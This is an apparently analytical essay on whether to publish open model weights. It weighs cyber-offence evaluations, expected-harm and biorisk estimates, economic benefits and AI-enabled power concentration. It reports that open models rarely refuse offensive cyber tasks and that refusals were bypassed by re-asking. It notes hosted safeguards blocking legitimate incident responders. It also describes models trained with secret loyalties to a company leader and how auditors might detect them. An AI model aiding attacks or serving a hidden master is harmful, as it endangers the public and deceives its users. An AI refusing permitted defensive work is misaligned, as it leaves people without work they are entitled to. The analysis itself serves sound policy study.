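In July 2026 AISI published the most careful comparison, which found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The second used simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker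 evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, also found that the model did best on short, well-defined technical tasks. This may suit defenders for now, because a software maintainer needs a model that can find one flaw and help fix it, while an intruder has to complete a whole chain of steps. But if open models fail at longer tasks because they plan badly, defenders will lose this advantage as planning improves, which every developer is working on.

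Newer open models have advanced further. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It had the most difficulty turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That assessment comes from the developer, though a company has little to gain from exaggerating a danger that delays its release.

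Open models rarely refuse offensive cyber tasks. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, although it may resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the unfinished benchmark is a poor basis for judging Opus 4.7's hacking skill.

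Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both criminals who send out attacks in bulk and volunteers with no budget who want to check a large body of code.

Companies that sell closed models have been among the loudest critics. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models whose cyber skills approach the best available. According to The Next Web, Anthropic once complained mostly about the theft of its intellectual property and now names safety as its main worry. These companies may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the government institutes, which tested the models and have no models to sell.

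### Do defenders need open weights?

The best evidence that defenders gain from access comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, carried out by AI agents belonging to OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff wanted a model to sort through the records of the break-in, which meant showing it large numbers of real attack commands. They first tried leading hosted models, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell incident responders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

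So GLM-5.2 was useful here because it did not refuse requests, the same trait SaferAI counted against it. Fortune (2026) notes that the switch drew more attention than the attack. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

But the incident does not show that defenders need open models as good as the attacker's, since GLM-5.2 did the job while months behind the closed frontier. The staff lacked a model that would answer them, and a developer can supply one without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register to use their most capable models for security work. Registering is little help once an attack is under way, but organisations can do it beforehand. The incident also weakens the case for the next open-weight release, since anyone in Hugging Face's position can already download GLM-5.2.

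Tests of defensive work suggest that the software built around a model can matter more than a few months of progress in the model itself. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes two such tests. Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, tested how well models find one common kind of flaw, with a penalty for false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups using Anthropic's Claude Code, at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system scored between 53% and 61%. In a test by Graphistry, another vendor, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems and a Claude model running inside Graphistry's software solved 35. Both companies were testing products they sell, so the size of their lead is doubtful. Still, a hospital with no security staff will probably gain more from a good product built on last year's model than from the weights of this year's model.

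Independent defenders provide the stronger case for open weights. Thousands of volunteers maintain widely used software, and no vetting scheme will reach all of them. In Commey's model, the case for release depends heavily on how much independent defenders add, which nobody has measured.

### The wait for patches

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

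Commey provides a way to work out how much this matters. The baseline assumes that everyone can use a published AI model at once, but an extension lets each group take some time to put it to use. If attackers still need no time, then with the baseline values in the simple version of Commey's model, release stops being better than controlled access when defenders need more than about eight months. In that time, defenders have to adopt the AI model, find the flaws, write the patches and get people to install them. Selected defenders, who are expected to be quick, take five months on average in the same baseline.

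Defenders differ greatly in how quickly they can patch flaws. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its customers in an afternoon, and browsers and phones mostly update themselves. Factory controllers, medical scanners and old office computers may go years without a patch, or never get one because the manufacturer has closed. Releasing a model that is good at finding flaws would probably make software on company-run servers safer within weeks, but make these rarely patched devices less safe for as long as they stay in use. I know of no measurement of the average effect.

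The effect of a release also depends on which skill improves. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a less clear lead at finding them. Both defenders and attackers need to find flaws. Exploiting them helps defenders see which repairs are urgent, but it is mostly useful to attackers. A release that improves exploitation much more than discovery is therefore worse for defenders than a general cyber score suggests.

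In the long run the balance may favor defenders, because developers can use the same model to check new software before anyone installs it. The danger is greatest during the transition, when attackers can search decades of old code with tools that its owners have not yet used. Early access for defenders is meant to shorten that period. Z.ai's two weeks were too brief to shorten it much, and Z.ai used them largely to test the model. Under Commey's baseline, a defender has about a 9% chance of getting protection in place during a two-week head start before sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

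### An expected-harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues used their formula, attempts times success times loss, to estimate the cost of cybercrime. They divided cybercrime into ten routes, from mass theft of passwords to attacks on whole countries, and chose inputs that give a total of $500 billion a year without AI. They took that total from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who compared 27 earlier estimates and gave a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes security spending as well as losses. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most victims never report.

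Password theft shows how the calculation works. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a loss of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. The calculation assumes that offering the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview on its developer's servers adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Across all ten routes, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

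Their access multiplier is 2 for open weights, 1 for public hosted access, and 0.45 to 0.6 for hosted access with safety filters, depending on the attacker. For vetted access, it ranges from 0.001 for petty criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

| What the developer would do instead of publishing | Added harm a year under that alternative | Further harm from publishing | Cut in existing losses that would cancel it |
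|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted access | $67.9 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |
| Hosted access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $96.5 billion | 19% |
| Vetted access | $0.3 billion | $135.5 billion | 27% |

The last two columns extend the figures of Anterola and colleagues, who set the benefit to defenders at zero, so access can only do harm in their model. The last column shows how much defenders would have to cut existing cybercrime, beyond what they could achieve under the alternative, for publication to break even. These percentages do not depend on the $500 billion, because every other figure scales with it. A 14% cut is demanding but imaginable, while a 27% cut would be an extraordinary success. Publishing is therefore much harder to justify for a developer that would otherwise restrict the model to vetted users.

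Anterola and colleagues take their limit on acceptable harm, $1 billion, from a California law on AI safety. To stay below it, a form of access could be only about 1.5% as dangerous as public hosted access. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident and theirs is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. Open weights exceed the limit by a factor of about 136, so no reasonable change to the multiplier would bring them under it, though counting defenders' gains could.

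The authors chose the multipliers, the split between routes and AI's effect on each, and they call these values priors that nobody has checked. For attacks on large companies, they assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs on AISI's simulated network, which had no one defending it. When they instead multiply the odds of each stage, they get 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

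A bigger problem is that most of the estimated total hardly depends on how capable the model is. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the estimate is still $49.9 billion under public hosted access, or about $100 billion with open weights, which is a fifth of all existing cybercrime losses. If that were right, the open models of early 2026 should already be causing a rise in losses that would show up in victim surveys.

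Their proposed capability threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't use the dollar figures. It requires extra safeguards once a model can complete AISI's 32-step network attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in all 15 of its runs, so GLM-5.2 probably falls below the threshold. It could then be released without extra safeguards, even though the dollar model would class its release as harmful. The threshold is the better guide because it rests on something AISI measured.

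Neither is much evidence about catastrophe. The most expensive event in the model costs $10 billion, and Anterola and colleagues assume that AI barely helps with attacks of that kind, so the two most destructive routes together add only about $10 million a year. Almost all of the $67.9 billion, which is equivalent to about 7,500 deaths a year at $9 million per life, belongs in B.

### Cyberattack and biological attack compared

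The two dangers differ in ways that change how a developer should weigh them.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of defence | Hours or days to write a patch, weeks to years to install it everywhere | About a year for a vaccine if everything goes well |
| Number of attackers | Over 100 million attempts a year in the Anterola model | Very few people try in any year |
| Worst case | $10 billion per event in the Anterola model, though a long failure of power or water could be far worse | Tens of millions of deaths, or more |
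| Recovery | Owners can usually restore data and replace machines | The dead stay dead, and the disease may keep spreading |

When there are many attackers, people can learn sooner that releasing a model was a mistake. If a published model makes fraud easier, banks will see it in their figures within months and can tighten their checks, but there may be no sign that a model has made a pandemic easier to start until one begins. Frequent small losses also leave time for defences to improve between them, which is a reason to tolerate more uncertainty about cyber risks than about biological ones.

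Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for cyberattacks and biological attacks but give no number for biology because the evidence is too thin. They explain that a strong model may add less to a biological attack than its knowledge suggests, because the attack has several stages that must all succeed, and some involve physical work that a language model does little to ease. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model can in principle do all of it.

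A model can therefore be too dangerous to publish because of its biology capabilities but acceptable on cyber risk, or the reverse. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology as a precaution, when no model had yet completed AISI's network attack. Publishing its weights would have crossed a biological threshold but not the cyber one. An excellent programming model whose developer had removed virology from its training data could cross only the cyber threshold.

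Gains in cyber defense do not easily make up for added pandemic risk. Suppose that publishing a model adds 30,000 expected pandemic deaths a year, the figure that follows from Greenblatt's stated inputs. At $9 million per life, defenders would have to use the model to prevent $270 billion of cyberattack losses a year to compensate, which is more than half of the world's total. Removing dangerous biology knowledge from the model before release would be much easier, and the model would remain almost as useful for patching software.

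## Everyday benefits set against rare disasters

B, the everyday term in the break-even inequality, includes what people gain from normal use of published weights, such as lower bills and private data, minus the harm from ordinary cybercrime. The gains come every year, whereas the disaster they have to outweigh will probably never happen.

### What closed access would not supply

A company that uses an open model to summarise contracts may gain a lot from it. But it could buy similar summaries from a closed developer, so the benefit of releasing the weights is only the difference in price, privacy or dependability. Every other commonly cited benefit should be measured the same way.

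| Benefit | How to measure it | What closed access already offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Extra cost of the cheapest closed model that does the job as well | Cheap closed models |
| Private and local use | What users pay to keep data on their own machines, and the value of uses that would not otherwise exist | Contracts about data handling, but nothing for offline use |
| Competition | Fall in closed models' prices after a comparable open release | Rivalry between closed developers |
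| Research access | Value of studies that need the weights | Access to a model's internals, if the developer grants it |
| Independence from a vendor | Yearly chance of a forced switch, times its cost | Accounts with several vendors |

Some uses pass the test easily. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease by photographing a leaf with a phone, even without a signal. No closed developer sells access to anything equivalent.

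However, the cassava model is small enough to fit on the phone, and most everyday use of open weights probably involves small models too. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the model size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Downloads understate the importance of large models, because a hosting company can download one once and serve thousands of customers. But a developer that withholds only its most capable model does not affect the farmers' diagnoses.

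Competition is harder to assess. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyze a developer, a company that adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers, and a later rival to the developer. The company learns the model's quirks, which makes switching expensive. Greater openness makes the rival's model easier to adopt, which protects the company from lock-in. But a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that expects to lose the company anyway has no reason to offer a low initial fee, and the higher fee can discourage the company from investing in its product. The problem can disappear if the company's experience carries over to the rival's model. So a government that requires openness cannot assume that more competition will leave users better off.

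### How much money open models save

The best estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which uses OpenRouter data on prices and usage between May and September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and cost about six times as much per token, although open models scored about 90% as high on benchmarks. For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark that week. Switching to these would have cut users' spending by about 70%. In a total market of $35.1 billion, that would save $24.8 billion a year.

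That figure is money users could have saved by switching but chose not to, in some cases for good reasons. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, notes that the estimate leaves out the cost of rebuilding software around a new model. Publishing another set of weights does not remove that cost.

Nagle and Yue's second calculation gives the better figure for B. It removes open models from the market and moves their users to the cheapest closed model that performs at least as well. Total spending rises by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. The rise is small because open models had only about 4% of revenue and closed developers also sell cheap models.

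Even this may overstate the gain to the world, since part of what customers save is revenue that closed developers lose. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that open models mostly shift profits between companies in the AI industry. On the other hand, Nagle and Yue did not count local use, the value of fine-tuning, or the knowledge that spreads from open models, and they think these could be worth more than what they measured. They also did not estimate how much cheap open models hold down the price of closed ones.

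### What changed in 2026

Open models have become much more popular since that study. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Those models' volume still nearly tripled, so open models mostly handled new work. A study by the consulting firm Capgemini found that in September open models had 72% of the traffic and 27% of the spending, and that their tokens were 87% cheaper on average (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, Reuters). Nearly six in ten of the 500 executives surveyed, all at companies with revenue above $1 billion, planned to use open models more.

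OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. Vercel's AI Gateway also passes requests to many models, and open models accounted for 29% of its tokens but under 4% of its spending in June, according to the *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Vercel reported that their share of spending rose to 8.6% in July. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found in August that large companies outside heavily regulated industries still rarely used open models.

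In Nagle and Yue's data, the saving equalled 24% to 84% of what users spent on open models. If that ratio still held and open models took 27% of spending across the whole market, the saving would be roughly 6% to 23% of the total, or $2.3 billion to $7.9 billion in a market of the size they assumed. If the market had also tripled, the top of the range would be about $24 billion. That estimate is generous, and its closeness to the $24.8 billion of unrealised savings is a coincidence.

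Pricing every open token at the average closed price would give a far larger number, about 1.6 times OpenRouter users' total spending. But users would not have bought that many tokens at that price, and many could have chosen a cheap closed model instead.

The strongest open models save less than the average suggests. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but only $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model that performs slightly worse. Similarly, in a test of cancer-treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found only three models that no other model beat on both cost and performance. Two were open models from Z.ai, which cost $2.07 and $3.73, and the third was Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60 and did no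 better. A hospital should therefore compare the open models with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than with GPT-5.5, which makes the saving look huge.

Privacy gains from open models may also grow more slowly than their use. In *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), Constellation Research expects companies' use of open models rented from hosting firms to grow faster than their use of open models they run themselves. Companies that rent still send their data to an outside firm, though they can change hosts without changing models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common obstacle was the cost of computing.

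### Greenblatt's comparison with world output

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt asks whether benefits like these could justify the 100,000 expected deaths a year in the estimate described earlier. He values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic:

- 100,000 deaths × $1 million = $100 billion a year
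- 100,000 deaths × $10 million = $1 trillion a year

World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so publishing the weights would have to raise it by roughly 0.1% to 1% to break even. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits are that large.

The estimates of savings support his doubt. Even the generous $24 billion is about a quarter of the lower figure and a fortieth of the higher one, and it covers all open models, including harmless ones. Nagle and Yue's own range of $350 million to $1.23 billion is at least 80 times too small. If the true death toll were 30,000 a year, as Greenblatt's stated inputs imply, the required benefit would fall to between $30 billion and $300 billion, still above every estimate of what users save.

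A supporter of release could reply that the unmeasured benefits are much larger than the measured ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a study that expects open-source software to contribute about 2.2% of national GDPs in the long run, but notes that few studies cover open-weight AI. By that measure, publishing the dangerous models would have to be worth between a twentieth and almost half of what all open-source software contributes. This is possible for a technology that may transform industries. But the 2.2% covers everything open-source software does, while Greenblatt's comparison counts only what the dangerous models can do that hosted access and weaker open models cannot.

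### Why the past is a poor guide to the largest losses

Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, unlike human height, where no single person is tall enough to change the average of a large crowd.

Suppose that publishing a model adds these risks every year. The numbers are invented.

| Deaths in the attack | Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
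| 30 million | 1 in 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | **27,100** |

The two largest attacks account for 96% of the expected deaths, but there is a 98% chance that neither would happen in a century. An average of the deaths observed over a hundred years would therefore almost certainly leave out the main danger, and developers release new frontier models every few months.

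The total also depends heavily on the chance of the billion-death attack, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the total would be 107,100. At 1 in 500,000, it would be 9,100. At $9 million per life, the loss from publishing the model ranges from about $80 billion to $960 billion a year, and analysts could not learn from any observation which end is closer to the truth.

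Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law:

**P(deaths > x) = (x₀ / x)^α**

Here x₀ is the smallest death toll considered, and α determines how fast larger tolls become rarer. If α is 0.5, a toll ten times as large is only about 3.2 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size then adds about 3.2 times as many expected deaths as the one before, and the sum stops growing only because the world's population is limited. If α is 2, each increase adds fewer expected deaths than the one before, and small events account for most of the total. An analyst with data only on small attacks cannot say much about which pattern holds for large ones, especially if different people with different skills would carry them out.

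### Three ways to weigh a steady gain against a rare loss

The break-even inequality weighs losses by expected value. If we count only everyday benefits and one kind of attack, it favors release when the added yearly chance of the attack is below the yearly benefit divided by the value of the lives the attack would take. For a benefit of $25 billion a year, a value of $9 million per life and an attack that kills 30 million people, the limit is an added chance of about 1 in 11,000 per year.

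Another approach puts *extra weight on disasters*. Thirty million deaths at once may be worse than the same number spread over decades, because a society can lose the hospitals, workers and public trust it needs to recover. If the developer counts each of these deaths as ten, the limit becomes ten times stricter. Greenblatt's price per life already allows for some of this damage, so anyone who uses his price should choose a smaller weight.

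A *fixed ceiling* is a maximum probability of disaster that no benefit can justify exceeding. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because a host's safeguards can reduce the risk.

The table shows the largest acceptable yearly chance of the 30-million-death attack under each rule.

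| Everyday benefit per year | Expected value | Tenfold weight on disasters | Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $25 billion | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $250 billion | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Greenblatt's increase in risk of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, exceeds every limit in the table, so on everyday benefits alone all three rules forbid releasing a model that dangerous. For a model that adds a risk of, say, 1 in 50,000 and has a benefit of $25 billion, expected value allows the release but the other two rules forbid it.

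A ceiling can be less cautious than the other tests. In the top row, it permits an added risk of 1 in 100,000, which amounts to 300 expected deaths a year, valued at $2.7 billion, in return for $1 billion in benefits. A developer should therefore apply a ceiling together with one of the other tests.

Extra weight also has to apply to every disaster in the inequality. Lasting concentration of power and loss of control are disasters too, so a developer who multiplies misuse deaths by ten should multiply those losses by ten as well. Dividing everything by the weight w then gives

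**B/w + (c × C) + (a × A) > m × M**

Giving catastrophes extra weight makes everyday benefits count for less, but it doesn't change how the three catastrophes compare with one another. Someone who supports release because it protects against concentrated power therefore has little reason to object to the extra weight. A limit on the risk of misuse favors withholding the model weights unless a matching limit applies to the dangers that withholding may increase.

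### Are the forecasts too weak to use?

Sceptics of these calculations object that measured benefits should count for more than guesses about events that have never happened. People are saving money with open models today, and nobody has started a pandemic with one. Sceptics also distrust the forecasts, because forecasters as a group greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. They add that anyone could use such calculations to block any technology by naming a large enough disaster and giving it a small probability.

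There are good replies to most of this. The absence of an AI-enabled pandemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because the invented example above would very probably also show no disaster so far. Ignoring the forecasts amounts to setting the added risk at zero, which is a more confident claim than any of the surveyed experts' median forecasts. The benefits are not well measured either. Nagle and Yue's estimates range from $350 million in savings that users realised to $48.3 billion that they could have realised under the most generous assumptions.

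We can test the objection by asking how wrong the forecasts would have to be. The table shows how many times too high each estimate of added deaths would have to be for everyday savings alone to justify release, valuing each life at $9 million.

| Savings per year | If the estimate is 100,000 deaths (Greenblatt) | If the estimate is 12,000 deaths (Righetti) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.23 billion | 730 times | 88 times |
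| $24.8 billion | 36 times | 4.4 times |

An overestimate by a factor of 4.4 is easy to believe, because Righetti's own 90% range starts at a tenth of the central estimate and only part of the rise would come from publishing weights, but a factor of 730 is hard to believe. Heavy tails make underestimates just as plausible, and probably put the average of Righetti's results well above the median. A sceptic who lowers the median because the evidence is weak has to lower the average too, but the average depends mostly on the worst cases, and the laboratory trial provides little information about those.

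The complaint about naming imaginary disasters is fair, but it applies to some forecasts more than others. People can separately check the inputs to Righetti's estimate, such as the number of science graduates and the share of novices who succeed with AI. The laboratory trial tested one of these inputs. A forecast that nobody can break into checkable parts, such as the one-in-50,000 chance of a billion deaths in the example above, deserves much less weight against a measured benefit.

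## Whether closed control concentrates power and whether open weights prevent it

Researchers could test one input to the forecasts of biological attack by putting novices in a laboratory. No experiment can show whether closed AI leads to dictatorship, which is the catastrophe that supporters of open weights most want to prevent. Their case depends on c, the amount by which release lowers the chance of a lasting concentration of power. That amount is the product of two numbers:

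**c = p × r**

Let p be the chance of a lasting concentration of power if developers keep their strongest models closed, and r the share of that chance that open weights would remove. Even if a dictatorship is a real danger, r may be tiny, in which case open weights would do little to prevent one.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme: AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company that overcharges its customers does not qualify, and neither does a dictator whom the army removes after five years. The third condition matters most for p, because the published numbers mostly describe events that might not last.

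### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that AI systems better than the top human experts could remove this check on rulers' power. It describes three ways this could happen.

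A leader could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them and use it to stage a coup. For example, an army might replace soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the manufacturer might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots may then carry out some illegal orders. Every step before the coup may be legal.

Someone could also build *secret loyalties* into a model. For example, an AI company's chief executive might have a model trained to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If AI systems do most of the company's research, that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might end up running military equipment. Davidson thinks this would be very hard to get away with today, because models are unreliable and too many people would notice.

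A few people could have *exclusive access* to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer leading developers, and because AI could replace the researchers within each developer who now need access to the best models.

A coup plotter might need only a small force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win, and a plotter's main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of an automated army to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

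Power could also become concentrated without a coup, as Hadshar discusses in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to care about voters than one that taxes their wages. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, which would make it harder to notice power becoming concentrated. Hadshar worked on both publications, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

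### Estimates of the chance

There are very few direct estimates of p. The closest is Davidson's figure of 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, which he called "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superhuman AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that anyone would attempt a coup, or that it would work. At 40% each, those two steps give 16%, and he added that the total might be higher because either a company or a president could try.

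The 10% needs three adjustments before it can serve as p:

- **Duration.** Davidson was estimating the chance of a coup, and some coups fail later. If half of them became permanent, the figure would be 5%.
- **Other countries.** He thinks leaders in China and Russia are at least as well placed to make their power permanent, which would raise a worldwide figure.
- **The starting point.** He was describing the world he expects, where open models already exist. If they already remove a tenth of the risk, the chance with only closed models would be about 11%.

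The best survey evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a standing panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert put the chance of at least three doing so at 5% in the same scenario.

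These forecasts are more useful than one person's guess, but they describe a different event. Some differences make the 25% too high to stand in for p. A country that becomes authoritarian can become democratic again, and the forecast does not require AI companies' control of their models to be the cause. Countries also turn authoritarian without advanced AI. Kaire (2026) cites a figure from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. Other differences make the 25% too low. The forecast excludes anything after 2040, and it would not count a coup in the United States alone, which would bring the total to only three authoritarian economies.

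A second survey, Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, drew 362 responses, mostly from North Americans, on who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Of these respondents, 46% expected only two or three actors to have this ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Having only two or three builders would make exclusive access much easier, though it is far from having one ruler.

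There are also good reasons to think p is low. 80,000 Hours points out that AI may be worse at persuasion or research than people fear, and that automated research may not give any developer a lasting lead. Voters, courts and rival companies would resist a seizure of power if they could see it coming. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Davidson agrees that this worry would help prevent a seizure of power, but only if companies take it seriously, and he expects many to deploy their systems widely anyway.

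An analyst could defend a p of 1% or of 20% without contradicting any of this evidence.

### What published weights would change

The strongest argument for open weights is that they prevent exclusive access to powerful models. Forethought argues that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the capabilities that help with a coup, because others could keep the group in check. If a company releases the weights of its best model, opposition parties and newspapers can use the model to work out what the company or the government is planning. Forethought wants developers to make strategic capabilities publicly available wherever possible, since it sees little danger of catastrophe from sharing them.

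Publishing a model's weights also makes secret loyalties riskier for whoever inserts them. Davidson told AXRP that a company might successfully train a disloyal model, and that someone might then invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy. A plotter would therefore want to lock the weights away. A company that has published them cannot do that, so anyone with a copy could run later tests on it.

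This protection has gaps. Forethought says auditors should have the training data and ideally the training code, but an ordinary open-weight release includes neither. The company might also run a different model from the one it published. Outsiders could check this if they could compare a digital fingerprint of the published file with one from the system in use. Forethought recommends such fingerprints to detect tampering inside a company, but an army is unlikely to let the public check its robots.

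Open weights also make countries and institutions less dependent on AI companies. Davidson worries that an American dictator could force the country's AI companies to charge the rest of the world extortionate prices, because other countries would have no other source of powerful AI. A good open-weight model would give them one. It would also give an alternative to a ministry or broadcaster that depends on one company and fears losing access.

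Open weights could help prevent concentration of power even when several closed companies compete. Forethought noted in 2025 that all the frontier developers were based in the United States, so one president could put pressure on all of them. But that president cannot withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Why the share may be small

Weights are of limited use without the computers to run them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain; a newspaper with the same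 weights might run ten.

How much the number of model copies matters depends on the task. Designing a new weapon may take millions of copies working for months, and an opponent with ten will not keep up. Ten copies may be enough to read a proposed law and find the clause that removes a court's power. Open weights therefore probably protect better against the gradual removal of legal checks than against a company building a secret army.

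Open models also trail the best closed ones by roughly three to six months on general ability, counting from the closed model's release. Forethought points out that companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. People who rely on open models could therefore be most of a year behind those who control the strongest system.

A lag of that length may be harmless at today's pace but decisive if AI starts doing most AI research. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate, longer than the gap between GPT-4 and the frontier models of early 2026. Publishing a model that can do research would give the followers the same tool, but they would have fewer chips to run it on.

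A developer planning to seize power would not publish the model it intends to use. Any protection from open weights therefore has to come from developers who are behind, or from a leader with no such plans. In the second case, the release removes a danger that was already small.

Open weights offer almost no protection against AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Davidson told AXRP that if a government controls the robots, other people cannot install their own software on them, however good it is. A civil servant could use an open model to check what the government's system recommends, but not after that system has taken their job.

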